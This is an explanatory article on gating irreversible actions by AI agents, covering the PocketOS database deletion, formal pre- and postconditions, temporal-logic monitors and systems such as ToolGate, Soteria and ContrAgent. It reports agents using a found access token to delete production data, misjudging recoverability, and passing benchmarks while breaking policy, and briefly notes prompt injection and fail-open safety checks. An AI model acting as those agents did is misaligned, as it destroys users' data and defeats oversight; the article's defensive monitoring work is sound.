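# Checking postconditions before AI agents take irreversible actions

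## Irreversible actions and the problem of checking a result in advance

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, sending email, issuing payments and changing database records. People can undo most of these actions, but not a sent email or a deletion without a backup, so actions like these need a check before they take effect. Programmers have long used postconditions, which are conditions that must hold after an action has run, to state what software must achieve. A postcondition can be precise enough for a program to test, which makes it an attractive requirement for an agent. But it concerns a state that does not yet exist when somebody has to decide whether the agent may go ahead.

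### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. This was the live database, which held real customers' data. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single request to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. In nine seconds, the request deleted a storage volume, including the backups that Railway kept in it.

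Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. He wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, answered that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious. Both agree that Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it requests, carried out the deletion immediately without requiring confirmation. Customers who deleted a volume by hand on Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours.

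PocketOS had included safety rules in the agent's text instructions. One rule forbade destructive or irreversible commands in git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user had asked for them. Deleting a volume through Railway's API is not a git command, so a program enforcing that rule to the letter would have allowed the request. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. An explanation that a model writes afterwards, on request, is weak evidence of what caused its behavior. The guess is still informative because a program could have tested it before the deletion by looking up whether production depended on that volume.

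Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Mason Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that Railway later restored the data, about 30 minutes after its chief executive contacted Crane, and Crane announced the recovery within three days of the deletion. Railway has since changed its API to delay every deletion by 48 hours.

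Similar reports have followed. In September, Sead Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* that in November a Claude agent assigned to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which the professor later recovered through Dropbox.

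### Degrees of reversibility

An action is reversible if a later action can restore the previous state. It is compensable if its effect can't be erased but a later action can offset it, usually with some loss. For example, a traveller who cancels a refundable booking gets the money back, perhaps minus a fee, but the hotel has still kept the room empty for a week. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect once it has left the system.

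Whether an action can be reversed may depend on the interface used and the time elapsed, as well as the tool. A request to delete the same volume was reversible on Railway's website and, as far as the customer could tell, irreversible through the API. Under the new policy, the deletion can be reversed for 48 hours, after which recovery depends on whatever copies exist elsewhere. A gate that uses this deadline can treat the action quite differently from one that uses only the tool's name.

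How far a backup can reverse a deletion depends largely on where it is stored and how old it is. A copy inside the volume does not protect against deletion of the volume. A three-month-old copy reverses the deletion only in part, and it can create new inconsistencies. Crane found that PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the restored database but still existed in the payment system, which went on billing them. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, but Crane did not know about them. Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had cascaded to the backups in a way that made them look unavailable in Railway's interface.

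Whether an action can be reversed also depends on who has already seen its effect. The sender can delete an email from an outbox, but once the recipient has read it, no later action removes what the recipient knows. Similarly, restoring a database does not undo the decisions people made while it was missing. Railway brought back PocketOS's reservations, but on the Saturday in between, people had turned up to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them.

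Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and communications as irreversible. It classes actions in a test environment as reversible, and actions through other companies' APIs as conditionally reversible. These are sensible defaults when nothing else is known about the system. Where better information exists, it should come from the system that holds the data, because agents misjudge whether actions can be reversed. When a Replit coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025, it was too pessimistic, telling the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin then recovered the data manually. The agent in the PocketOS case was too optimistic, guessing that a deletion would stay within the staging environment, and its error did far more damage.

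Irreversible actions seem to be a small part of what agents do. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls sampled from its public API, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The sample covers one provider around the turn of 2026, software engineering made up nearly half the traffic, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Claude also judged each call in isolation, but whether a deletion is reversible often depends on facts that do not appear in the call, as the Railway case shows. If the order of magnitude is right, though, a slow or expensive check on irreversible actions alone would leave more than 99% of agents' actions unaffected.

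### States, traces, monitors and gates

An agent acts through tool calls. The model writes the name of a tool and the details the tool needs, such as "refund, order 1041, 30 euros". Ordinary software carries out the call and returns a result, which the model reads before it writes the next call. In the PocketOS case, the decisive call was a one-line command that sent Railway the token and a volume's identifier.

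The state is how things stand at a given moment, including the rows in the database, the money in the accounts and the messages in people's inboxes. No program has access to all of it. A program that supervises an agent usually works from a trace, the ordered record of actions and results that it can read. The trace can omit important facts. For example, the request to Railway contained a volume's identifier but nothing to indicate that a business was running on it.

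Let s be the state before an action and s′ the state after it. A precondition P(s) must hold before the action runs, for example that the order exists or that the account is open. A postcondition Q(s, s′) must hold after the action has run. It usually mentions both states, since checking that a balance fell by exactly 30 euros, for example, requires comparing the new balance with the old one. The part of a postcondition that lists what the action must leave unchanged is called the frame condition. People tend to forget it, since someone who asks for a file to be deleted rarely thinks to add that the other files should stay.

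A monitor is a program that reads a trace and reports whether a rule is satisfied, violated or not yet known to be either, but it doesn't stop actions itself. A gate allows, blocks or replaces a proposed action before it takes effect, and may use a monitor's verdict to decide. Together they are close to what Partnership on AI calls real-time failure detection, in which automated monitoring follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, then halts the agent or calls in a human.

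The most common check before an agent acts today is probably a person clicking "approve". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users by default to approve every action, but many turn this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share exceeds 40% by the 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they still supervise it, but by stepping in when something goes wrong rather than approving actions beforehand. This is reasonable for reversible work but does little to prevent a deletion that finishes in nine seconds.

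A gate also has to sit outside the model. Crane concluded from the PocketOS deletion that instructions in a prompt are only advice, and that enforcement belongs in the API, the token system and the code that handles destructive requests. This view has considerable merit, because a server can refuse a request even when the model ignores its instructions.

### Why the result has to be judged before it exists

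Suppose a gate must enforce a postcondition Q(s, s′). When the gate must allow or block an action, it can have some information about the current state s, but the resulting state s′ does not exist yet. This hardly matters for a reversible action, because the system can run the action, test Q, and undo the action if the test fails. The same procedure works for a compensable action, though with drawbacks. It fails for an irreversible action, because by the time anyone can evaluate Q, the action can't be undone or compensated for.

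Even an excellent postcondition can only detect damage if it is checked after the action. PocketOS could have had a monitor that tested after every action whether the production database still existed and answered queries. The monitor would have reported a violation within seconds of the deletion, but the volume would already have been gone. The report could still have stopped the agent's next action and started the recovery early.

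There are three ways round the problem:

- **Turn the postcondition into a precondition.** One works out what must be true of the present state for the result to come out right, and the gate tests that.
- **Predict the result.** The gate uses a model of the environment to estimate the state the action would lead to, and blocks the action if a violation is certain or too likely.
- **Stage the effect and check it before release.** The system prepares the effect but holds it back, a program inspects what it has prepared, and only then does the system commit it.

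In each case the gate checks a stand-in for the real result, so it can be wrong when the two differ. A calculated precondition depends on a correct description of what the action does, and a prediction depends on an accurate model. With staging, the effect on release may differ from the one the program inspected, for instance because the data changed in the meantime.

### A refund agent and five rules

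Suppose an online shop has an agent that deals with refund requests. It has four tools: it can read orders, issue refunds, send emails and delete customer accounts. Reading an order changes nothing. A refund is compensable at best, since the shop can ask for the money back or bill the customer again, with some trouble and no certainty of success. An email is irreversible once it has gone out. Deleting an account is irreversible too, because this shop keeps no backup of deleted accounts. The shop wants the agent to obey five rules:

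- **R1.** Total refunds on an order never exceed the sum paid.
- **R2.** The customer's identity is checked before any refund.
- **R3.** Every refund is eventually followed by a notice to the customer.
- **R4.** No email reveals another customer's personal data.
- **R5.** Deleting one account changes no other record.

Suppose a customer paid 80 euros, has already been refunded 50, and now asks for another 50. If the agent issues the second refund, the total refunded will be 100 euros, which violates R1. The shop's records contain everything needed to predict this before the money moves, provided that they are complete and nobody else is refunding the same order at the same time.

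R2 is about the order of events. The balance after a refund is the same whether or not anyone checked the customer's identity, so testing the final balance cannot show whether R2 was met. The gate has to find a check of this particular customer in the trace, so the shop's sign-in system must record whom it checked and the outcome.

R3, by contrast, concerns what happens after a refund, when the shop must eventually send a notice. Since "eventually" sets no deadline, the shop has not violated R3 if it still hasn't sent the notice an hour or even a week later. A customer who never gets a notice has a fair complaint under R3, but can never prove it, because the shop could still send the notice later.

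Whether a text satisfies R4 depends on its meaning. A program can search a draft email for other customers' names and addresses. It will have more trouble catching a sentence that tells the recipient that the other person at their address returned the same ring last week, because the sentence reveals a lot about that person without naming them.

R5 is a frame condition, and it is easy to break by accident. Databases often delete linked records along with the one a user selects, so removing an account may also remove invoices that the shop's bookkeepers need, or a delivery address that two members of a household share. Whoever approves the request sees only the one account it names. Railway's cascading deletion was a failure of this kind. The agent's request named a single volume, but deleting it also left the customer unable to see the backups.

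## Contracts that state what an action must leave true

Rules like the shop's R1 to R5 need a form that a program can test. The usual one dates from 1969, when the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a notation now usually written {P} C {Q}, which means that if P holds when the command C starts, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. It doesn't guarantee that C finishes. In the 1980s Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, treated P and Q as a contract between two pieces of software. The caller must make sure that P holds before the call, and the tool must then make Q true. So if P is false when the call arrives, the caller is at fault, and if P was true but Q is false afterwards, either the tool is faulty or its description is wrong.

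When an agent calls a tool, the model is the caller. Before the call, a gate can test only the caller's side of the contract, the precondition P, so it helps to move as much of the postcondition Q as possible into P. For simple tools, this can be done mechanically.

### Deriving the check for a refund

In 1975 Edsger Dijkstra defined the weakest precondition of a command C for a result Q, written wp(C, Q). It is the condition that holds in exactly those states from which C is certain to finish with Q true. Any other precondition that guarantees Q implies this one.

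Let p be the sum a customer paid for an order, r the total refunded so far, and a the amount the agent now proposes to refund. The refund tool replaces r with r + a, which programmers write as r := r + a. R1 requires r ≤ p afterwards. To find out what must hold beforehand, one takes the postcondition and puts r + a, the value that r is about to have, in place of r:

wp(r := r + a, r ≤ p) = (r + a ≤ p)

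The refunds so far plus the proposed refund must not exceed the sum paid. A customer who paid 80 euros and has had 50 back can get another 30, but not another 50. The gate reads the sum paid and the amount already refunded from the shop's database, and the proposed refund from the call.

The weakest precondition blocks only the refunds that would violate R1. A gate that allowed refunds only on orders with no earlier refund, and only up to the sum paid, would also guarantee R1, but it would refuse the customer the 30 euros. The weakest precondition for several actions in a row can be found by calculating backwards from the last one. If the agent plans to refund a and then b, the condition to test at the start is r + a + b ≤ p.

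This derivation depends on knowing that the tool does r := r + a and nothing else. Suppose the shop's payment company sometimes adds a shipping fee of up to 5 euros to a refund, and the shop can't tell when. The gate must then assume the worst case and test r + a + 5 ≤ p, which blocks some refunds that would have kept the total within p. If the fee has no known limit, no state guarantees the result, and the gate has to block every refund. It is worse if the shop doesn't know about the fee, because the gate will keep testing r + a ≤ p and let violations through, and nothing in the derivation will look wrong. Likewise, anyone who had described Railway's deletion request as removing one volume would have derived a precondition that left out the backups.

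Many agent systems test a different kind of precondition, one that concerns only whether a call can run. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a program that identifies what a coding agent's proposed command assumes, such as that a file exists, and checks it before the command runs. On 2,508 actions labelled by experts, 94% of its warnings were correct, and its scores imply that it caught about 72% of the faulty calls. It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 17.73 seconds for the strongest model they tried as a judge. When the program can't decide whether a condition holds, it lets the call pass. That is the wrong default for an irreversible action, though it's sensible when a faulty call would probably just produce an error message.

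The PocketOS deletion would have passed a test of whether the call could run, because the volume existed and the token was valid. Only a precondition derived from a postcondition rules out calls that can run but would have an unacceptable result.

### What else changed, and what was left undone

A deletion needs a frame condition such as R5 because the obvious postcondition, "this account no longer exists", would also hold if the tool had deleted the entire customer table. Taken literally, though, R5 fails every time, because each deletion adds a line to the audit log and lowers the count of active customers by one. Whoever writes the contract has to list these exceptions, and a careless list can again let changes to the invoices go undetected.

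R5 also has a weakest precondition. Let D(x) be the set of records the database removes when somebody deletes account x, including linked records it deletes automatically. R5 requires that D(x) contain only x, so the gate must check beforehand that no other record would be deleted along with x, which it can do with an ordinary database query. In the case of the shared delivery address, the query would find the link and the gate would block the deletion.

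Some formal languages supply the frame condition automatically. In PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, each action has an add list of facts it makes true and a delete list of facts it makes false. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) gives the next state as (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a), which is the current facts with those on the delete list removed and those on the add list added. All other facts stay the same. This is convenient for planning but risky for a gate, because it assumes what R5 is supposed to check. If the delete list for "delete account" names only the account, the model predicts that the invoices will survive, and R5 passes every time. The gate has to consult the real database's linking rules instead.

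A postcondition can also be too weak to confirm that the action itself was completed. A plausible test for account deletion, "the customer can no longer sign in," passes even if the tool has disabled the password but kept the customer's name and address. "The order shows a refund" passes even if the shop has recorded the refund but the payment company has not sent the money.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a specification as sound if every result it accepts is one the user intended, and complete if it accepts every result the user intended. A postcondition that is too weak may be complete, but it isn't sound. In the paper's example, a function must return the last position at which a list of numbers falls, or −1 if the list never falls. A model wrote the specification 30 times. The most common version, which appeared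 8 times, accepted −1 for any list, while a correct version appeared 5 times. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the right answer is 1, counting from zero, but a faulty program that returned −1 would have passed the most common version.

### ToolGate: checking the result before believing it

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, gave each of an agent's tools a precondition and a postcondition. Their system also keeps a trusted state, which is a table of facts that the agent may rely on. When the model asks for a tool, the system goes through these steps:

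1. It retrieves a shortlist of suitable tools and skips any whose precondition is false in the trusted state.
2. It fills in the details of the call and runs the tool.
3. It tests what the tool returned against the tool's postcondition.
4. If the result passes, it updates the trusted state. If not, it discards the result, marks the tool as failed and tries the next one on the shortlist.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about the weather in New York. The first tool returns a temperature and "sunny" but no humidity, which its postcondition requires. The system discards the answer and calls a second weather service, whose answer passes.

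On three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses live tools, GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time on average with ToolGate, compared with 51.5% with the best rival method. Success fell to 52.5% without the precondition check and to 46.2% without the postcondition check. ToolGate rejected 29.4% of all tool calls on this benchmark, 17.6% on preconditions and 11.8% on postconditions. The most common reason for rejection was an invented value before the call, such as the identifier of a file that doesn't exist, and an empty result after it.

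Checking the postcondition only after the tool has run is a problem when the action is irreversible. Roughly one call in eight ran and then failed its postcondition. The contracts Liu and colleagues spell out are for a video search, weather lookups and a directory listing, where discarding a result does no harm. With a refund tool, the same loop could break R1. Suppose a customer has paid 80 euros and had 50 back, and the agent refunds the remaining 30. The money moves, but the reply lacks a confirmation number, so the postcondition fails and the trusted state still shows 50 refunded. The system then tries another refund tool. Its precondition holds, since 50 + 30 ≤ 80, and the customer gets another 30 euros, bringing the total refunded to 110.

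The postcondition check protects the agent's record of the world and its later decisions from bad data, but it doesn't prevent the call from doing harm. It can even make the record less accurate by erasing a payment that really happened. After a postcondition fails on an irreversible tool, the system should stop and find out what the tool did, which can be difficult.

Liu and colleagues describe their precondition test as a weakest precondition, but their formula refers to the tool's result, which isn't available before the call. In practice, the system tests whatever precondition the contract contains without deriving it from the postcondition, so a contract author who forgets to write r + a ≤ p gets no warning.

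### Soteria: proving the plan before the first call

An agent can also pass a test of the final state after breaking a rule along the way. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on tau²-bench, a benchmark that has agents serve simulated customers and scores them by the final state of a database. A customer wanted to cancel two airline bookings. The agent upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both without checking whether the customer had already flown part of either trip. The airline's policy forbids this, but the benchmark gave full credit because it expected the cancellations.

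Soteria therefore combines contracts for single tools with policy rules about the whole sequence of calls. Before calling any tool, the model writes a plan in a small programming language, specifying the calls, their order and the conditions for each branch. Dafny, a program that checks proofs about software, then tries to prove that every call meets its tool's precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy.

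Dafny works forwards through the plan, keeping a formula for everything known so far. After each call, it adds the tool's postcondition to the formula. Before the next call, it must prove that tool's precondition from the formula and the condition of the current branch. It also keeps a log of the calls on each path to check rules about order. In an example from He and colleagues, a plan looks up a booking, confirms that it is less than 24 hours old and cancels it. No path contains the required check for flown flights, so Dafny rejects the plan and reports the rule that failed. The model then has up to eight retries to repair the plan.

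Models don't always follow their plans, and some plans never pass in full, so Soteria also has a monitor that checks each proposed call against the contracts and the policy and blocks any that would violate either. After each call, the monitor tests the tool's postcondition, and Soteria aborts the run if the test fails. A failed postcondition means the tool doesn't behave as its contract specifies, so no proof that used the contract can be trusted. For irreversible actions, aborting is a better response than ToolGate's, although it comes too late to prevent the call that revealed the problem.

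He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models and counted no violations, while every other method had violations on at least 7% of tasks. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative. For the online shop, the figures were 90.4% and 46.5%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and office tools, the model completed only 18.6% of tasks without a violation when using Soteria. Unguarded, it finished 30.2% of those tasks, but only 11.6% without a violation.

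He and colleagues counted violations with the same 98 formulas that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor will get a perfect score of 100% almost by definition. Breaking a policy clause that no formula covers doesn't count as a violation. They did check the policies clause by clause for gaps, which took a few hours per benchmark, and they corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results.

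Verifying the plans prevented few violations on its own. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with unverified plans and 10 with verified ones, while Gemini 3 Flash committed 27 and 24. Both counts fell to zero only when He and colleagues added the monitor. Verified plans probably help more by showing the agent another way forward when the monitor blocks a call, though the size of that benefit is uncertain. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer retries, Soteria completed 50.8% of the airline tasks without a violation, and AgentSpec, a monitor without plans, completed 48.0%, a difference within the margin of error. In a single run with Claude Haiku 4.5, Soteria led the best alternative by 40 percentage points.

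### Three levels of assurance

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) analyzes 496 places where 40 popular open-source systems, among them Codex and Gemini CLI, call a model and act on the reply. It treats the model call as the command C. The precondition restricts when and with what input the program may call the model, and the postcondition restricts which replies the program may accept.

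A model's reply is only text until the program acts on it. If the reply proposes a refund of 50 euros, then "the amount is no more than what is left" is both a postcondition of the model call and a precondition of the refund. The program can test it before any money moves.

Weng and colleagues found 5,017 constraints in the code and prompts, and sorted them by how strongly the program enforces them. The examples in this table apply their levels to the shop's refund agent:

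| Level | What the program does | Example | Share of constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | Asks the model to comply and never checks | The instructions forbid deleting accounts with open invoices | about 22% |
| Code-checked | Tests the value, and rejects or repairs a bad one | The program looks for open invoices and refuses the deletion | 70.5% |
| Capability-bound | Withholds the means of violating the rule | The agent's access token can't delete accounts | 7.6% |

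A constraint that exists only in the prompt fails whenever the model makes a mistake or follows malicious instructions instead. A code check fails only if it has a bug, and an agent can't misuse a capability it lacks. PocketOS relied on the weakest of these protections, the prompt, for its rule about destructive commands. A token that could only manage web domains would have provided the strongest, because the agent would have been unable to run those commands.

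The program itself enforces 78% of the constraints, but that figure covers only constraints that somebody thought of. To find the missing ones, Weng and colleagues had one AI agent describe the purpose of each model call and a second agent, which never saw the code, derive the constraints that such a call needs. Human reviewers checked both. The programs only partly met or entirely missed 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints and 72% of the expected postconditions. Although 82% of the call sites had code checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% satisfied their whole contract. Other analysts might have written more lenient contracts and found a higher figure, but only a very different standard would close a gap that large.

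Most of the inadequate checks test the form of a reply but not its meaning. STORM, a system that writes research articles, uses a model to judge whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a refusal worded any other way counts as approval. Gemini CLI has an optional safety check that uses a model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with a policy. The code allows the call if the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, so an outage disables the protection. The programs provided the strongest level in only 25% of the cases where a constraint needed it.

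Many gaps are harmless in practice. Weng and colleagues traced 1,697 of them and found 290 through which a bad reply could do damage. They then triggered 38 distinct weaknesses, and in every case a small change to the code stopped the original attack. Most of these changes were checks that a programmer could have written at any time if someone had stated the requirement.

### Turning written rules into formulas

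Companies keep their rules in prose, so somebody has to translate them into a formal language. Language models do this quickly, and their output usually looks right, but it can be wrong. In 2024, Zuo and colleagues had GPT-4o translate descriptions of simple planning tasks, such as stacking blocks, into PDDL, a language for planning problems. Of its translations, 96.1% were well-formed and 94.4% described a problem that planning software could solve, but only 24.8% described the problem in the text. In around 70% of cases, therefore, a planner would have found a valid solution to the wrong problem.

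GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer figures are better but hard to compare. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and called specification the bottleneck of the field, but they quote a range of 24.8% to 34.2% correct from only one benchmark. They gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty. Dai and colleagues cite a test of a much easier task, writing Python contracts for short programming exercises. Among GPT-5's contracts that raised no false alarm on a correct program, only 39.5% rejected every faulty version of that program.

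*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, a paper from July 2026, lists typical errors. Models misuse the formal language, read more into a sentence than it contains, cover only the common cases, or forget part of the sentence. A forgotten condition can make a gate too permissive, and an invented one can make it block legitimate actions. A syntax check can miss either error. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that in mathematics, even a proof assistant can accept a formal statement that mistranslates its source.

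The obvious remedy is to ask another model to check the meaning, but this used to work badly. In a preliminary experiment for *Text2World* (2025), a model checking PDDL descriptions for errors of meaning was right 55.0% of the time, little better than a coin toss. Newer systems still depend on such a judge. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translated an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records into Cedar, a language for access rules. A program checked the drafts for syntax errors and contradictions, and a model judged whether they captured the policy.

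They then replayed recorded runs through the finished rules. On ordinary tasks, agents tried to change a record in 259 runs, and the rules blocked 253 of them. Mondl and colleagues read this as a sign of broad coverage, because hand-written rules had covered only 23 of the 88. They may be right that the agents were breaking the policy, since the original benchmark had no safety policy and two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change. But a single rule against every change would have blocked all 259. Mondl and colleagues didn't measure whether agents could still do their work under the rules, so we can't tell from this result whether the translation is good or far too strict.

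### Whether cheaper proofs help

In Soteria, Dafny had at most ten seconds to prove each step of a plan, while people spent hours checking the formulas. Speeding up the proofs wouldn't reveal a missing rule. As Dai and colleagues note, no program can compare a formula with what the user had in mind, because only the user knows that.

A solver can, however, compare formulas with each other. Dai and colleagues have a model write the same specification in two formal languages, designed so that the model can't reuse the structure of its first answer. They accept the result only if a solver proves that the two versions are equivalent. A mistake is less likely to survive if the model has to make it twice in different ways. On two sets of programming exercises, the specifications that passed this check and accepted the correct answers rejected 98.6% and 96.2% of faulty programs, compared with 92.8%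 and 78.3% for the best alternative. The two versions can still match and be wrong if the model misunderstands the text in the same way both times.

In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) argue that what a formula must satisfy depends on its purpose. A formula that a gate enforces must be sufficient, meaning that everything it lets through satisfies the written rule, though it may be stricter than the rule. A formula that somebody relies on, such as a tool's postcondition in one of Soteria's proofs, must be necessary, meaning that it states only what the tool guarantees. Translation is easier because neither kind of formula has to match the original sentence exactly.

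Acar and Goldweber's method has one model generate several formulas for an English sentence, and a solver sorts them by strictness. A second model then works from the strictest formula towards looser ones, checking at each step only whether the extra cases that the looser formula admits would still satisfy the sentence. In 20 Amazon Web Services security rules that experts assessed, the method never chose a formula that was unsafe to enforce, whereas a majority vote among the candidates did so in 25% of cases. Among 152 further statements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices, though they inspected only the cases that a model had flagged. They proved their theorems in Lean, a proof assistant, but the guarantee of safety holds only if the second model's checks against the English sentence are correct.

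The method also produces a formula for the cases that remain ambiguous. For example, R1 limits refunds to "the sum paid", and a customer may have paid 60 euros by card and 20 with a voucher. A limit of 60 euros is safe to enforce on either reading. Refunds between 60 and 80 euros are ambiguous, and the shop's manager can settle them by deciding whether the voucher counts. Proofs that are easy to produce are valuable here because they narrow a vague worry about the translation to a decision that a person can make.

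They could also help check the other assumption behind every contract, that the tool does what its description says. If the shop wrote its own refund tool, it could try to prove from the source code that the tool performs r := r + a and changes nothing else. PocketOS could not have done this for Railway's deletion request, because the code belonged to Railway.

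## Monitors that decide from the record of actions so far

The check for R1 needs only figures that the shop's database holds when the agent proposes a refund. R2, which requires an identity check before any refund, is harder to check because the call "refund, order 1041, 30 euros" looks the same whether or not the agent has checked who is asking. A gate that checks only this call must either allow every refund or block them all. Attackers can exploit this. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that instructions hidden in an email or web page can steer an agent into a harmful sequence of calls, each of which is ordinary by itself.

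The shop could add an "identity checked" flag to its database and test it as a precondition. A programmer would then have to decide, for every such rule, which facts to store and when to update them. A monitor can do this bookkeeping automatically if someone writes the rule as a formula about the trace.

### R2 as a formula and as an automaton

The usual language for such formulas is linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977. It originally described runs that never end. An agent's session does end, as does a business process such as handling an order, so monitors for both often use a version for finite traces. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, define it precisely. A formula is true or false at each step of a trace, and three operators are enough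 for the shop's rules:

- G φ ("always φ") is true if φ holds at this step and at every later step.
- F φ ("eventually φ") is true if φ holds at this step or at some later step.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true if ψ holds at this step or a later one, and φ holds at every step from now until then.

Let "refund" be true at any step where the agent issues a refund, and "check" at any step where an identity check succeeds. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", R2 becomes:

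(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

The left side requires a check to succeed at some point and forbids refunds until then. Requiring a successful check is too strict when a customer only wants to know when a parcel will arrive, so the right side allows sessions without any refund.

A program can translate every formula of this logic into a finite automaton, which consists of a fixed set of states and a table giving the next state after each step. R2 needs three states:

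- *Unchecked* is the starting state. A successful check leads to *Checked*, a refund leads to *Violated*, and any other action changes nothing.
- *Checked* is final. No later action, including a refund, leads out of it.
- *Violated* is also final, so a check that comes after the refund doesn't repair the violation.

Here are two sessions with the same three calls in a different order:

| Step | Compliant session | State afterwards | Violating session | State afterwards |
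|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read order 1041 | Unchecked | Read order 1041 | Unchecked |
| 2 | Identity check succeeds | Checked | Refund 30 euros | Violated |
| 3 | Refund 30 euros | Checked | Identity check succeeds | Violated |

A gate can stop the violating session at step 2. Before the refund runs, it looks up which state the refund would lead to, finds *Violated*, and blocks the call. The automaton stays in *Unchecked*, and the agent can still check the customer's identity and try again.

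This version assumes one customer per session. If the agent served two, checking the first would also allow refunds for the second, so the monitor would need a separate copy of the automaton for each customer.

### Four verdicts

A monitor has to judge a session while it is still running. De Giacomo and colleagues use four verdicts, two of which divide "not yet known" by whether the session would comply if it ended now. R3, the example for the last verdict, requires a notice after every refund and can be written G (refund → F notice), where → means "if, then".

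| Verdict | Meaning | Example | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | Every continuation complies | R2 after a successful check | Allows the call and can stop evaluating the rule |
| Permanently violated | No continuation complies | R2 after a refund without a check | Blocks the call that would lead here |
| Currently satisfied | The session complies so far, but a later action could violate the rule | R2 before any check or refund | Allows the call and keeps monitoring |
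| Currently violated | The session doesn't comply yet, but a later action could put this right | R3 after a refund, before the notice | Allows the call and asks for the missing action before the session ends |

A gate that blocked every call leaving a rule unsatisfied would refuse all refunds, because the notice can only come after the refund. But a gate that blocks only permanent violations can't enforce R3, which never gets a final verdict while the session is open.

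*Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) applies the same four verdicts to rules that compare numbers, such as R1's limit on refunds. These verdicts concern what could happen next, however unlikely. Estimating the likelihood of a violation would require a model of the agent's behavior, which some other systems learn from past runs.

### ContrAgent: one checker for blocking and grading

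*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents a monitor of this type called ContrAgent. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent builds on the company's open-source software. Its formulas combine predicates, which are simple tests of a tool call and the session so far. Some predicates test a discrete fact, such as which tool the agent called, whether a result matches a pattern, or whether the caller holds a permission. Others compare a number, such as the amount of a refund or the count of transfers to date, with a limit. Ordinary code evaluates all of them, so the same trace always gets the same verdict.

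Xiao and colleagues' formula for "refund only after a policy check" has the same form as R2, but its predicate is true whenever the agent calls the checking tool, whatever the result. Using that kind of predicate in R2 would allow a refund after a failed identity check. The contract should test the tool's result instead, which ContrAgent also supports.

A contract in ContrAgent binds the agent rather than a tool. Its assumption covers what the environment must supply, such as valid authorization data from a policy service. Its guarantee covers what the agent must do, such as keeping refunds within the authorized amount. If the assumption is permanently violated, the contract no longer applies and the agent isn't at fault. If the guarantee is permanently violated and the assumption isn't, the agent is responsible. ContrAgent rejects the event in either case, but an operator can use the distinction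 to decide where to look for the problem. ContrAgent can make this distinction only for failures that show in the trace. A predicate can detect a missing or malformed reply from the shop's sign-in system, but not a well-formed reply that confirms the wrong person.

A language model drafts the contracts as formulas from a policy document, and a program connects the formulas to the available predicates. The formulas are then translated back into English for people to review. ContrAgent also tests whether all the contracts can be satisfied together and reports the smallest sets that conflict.

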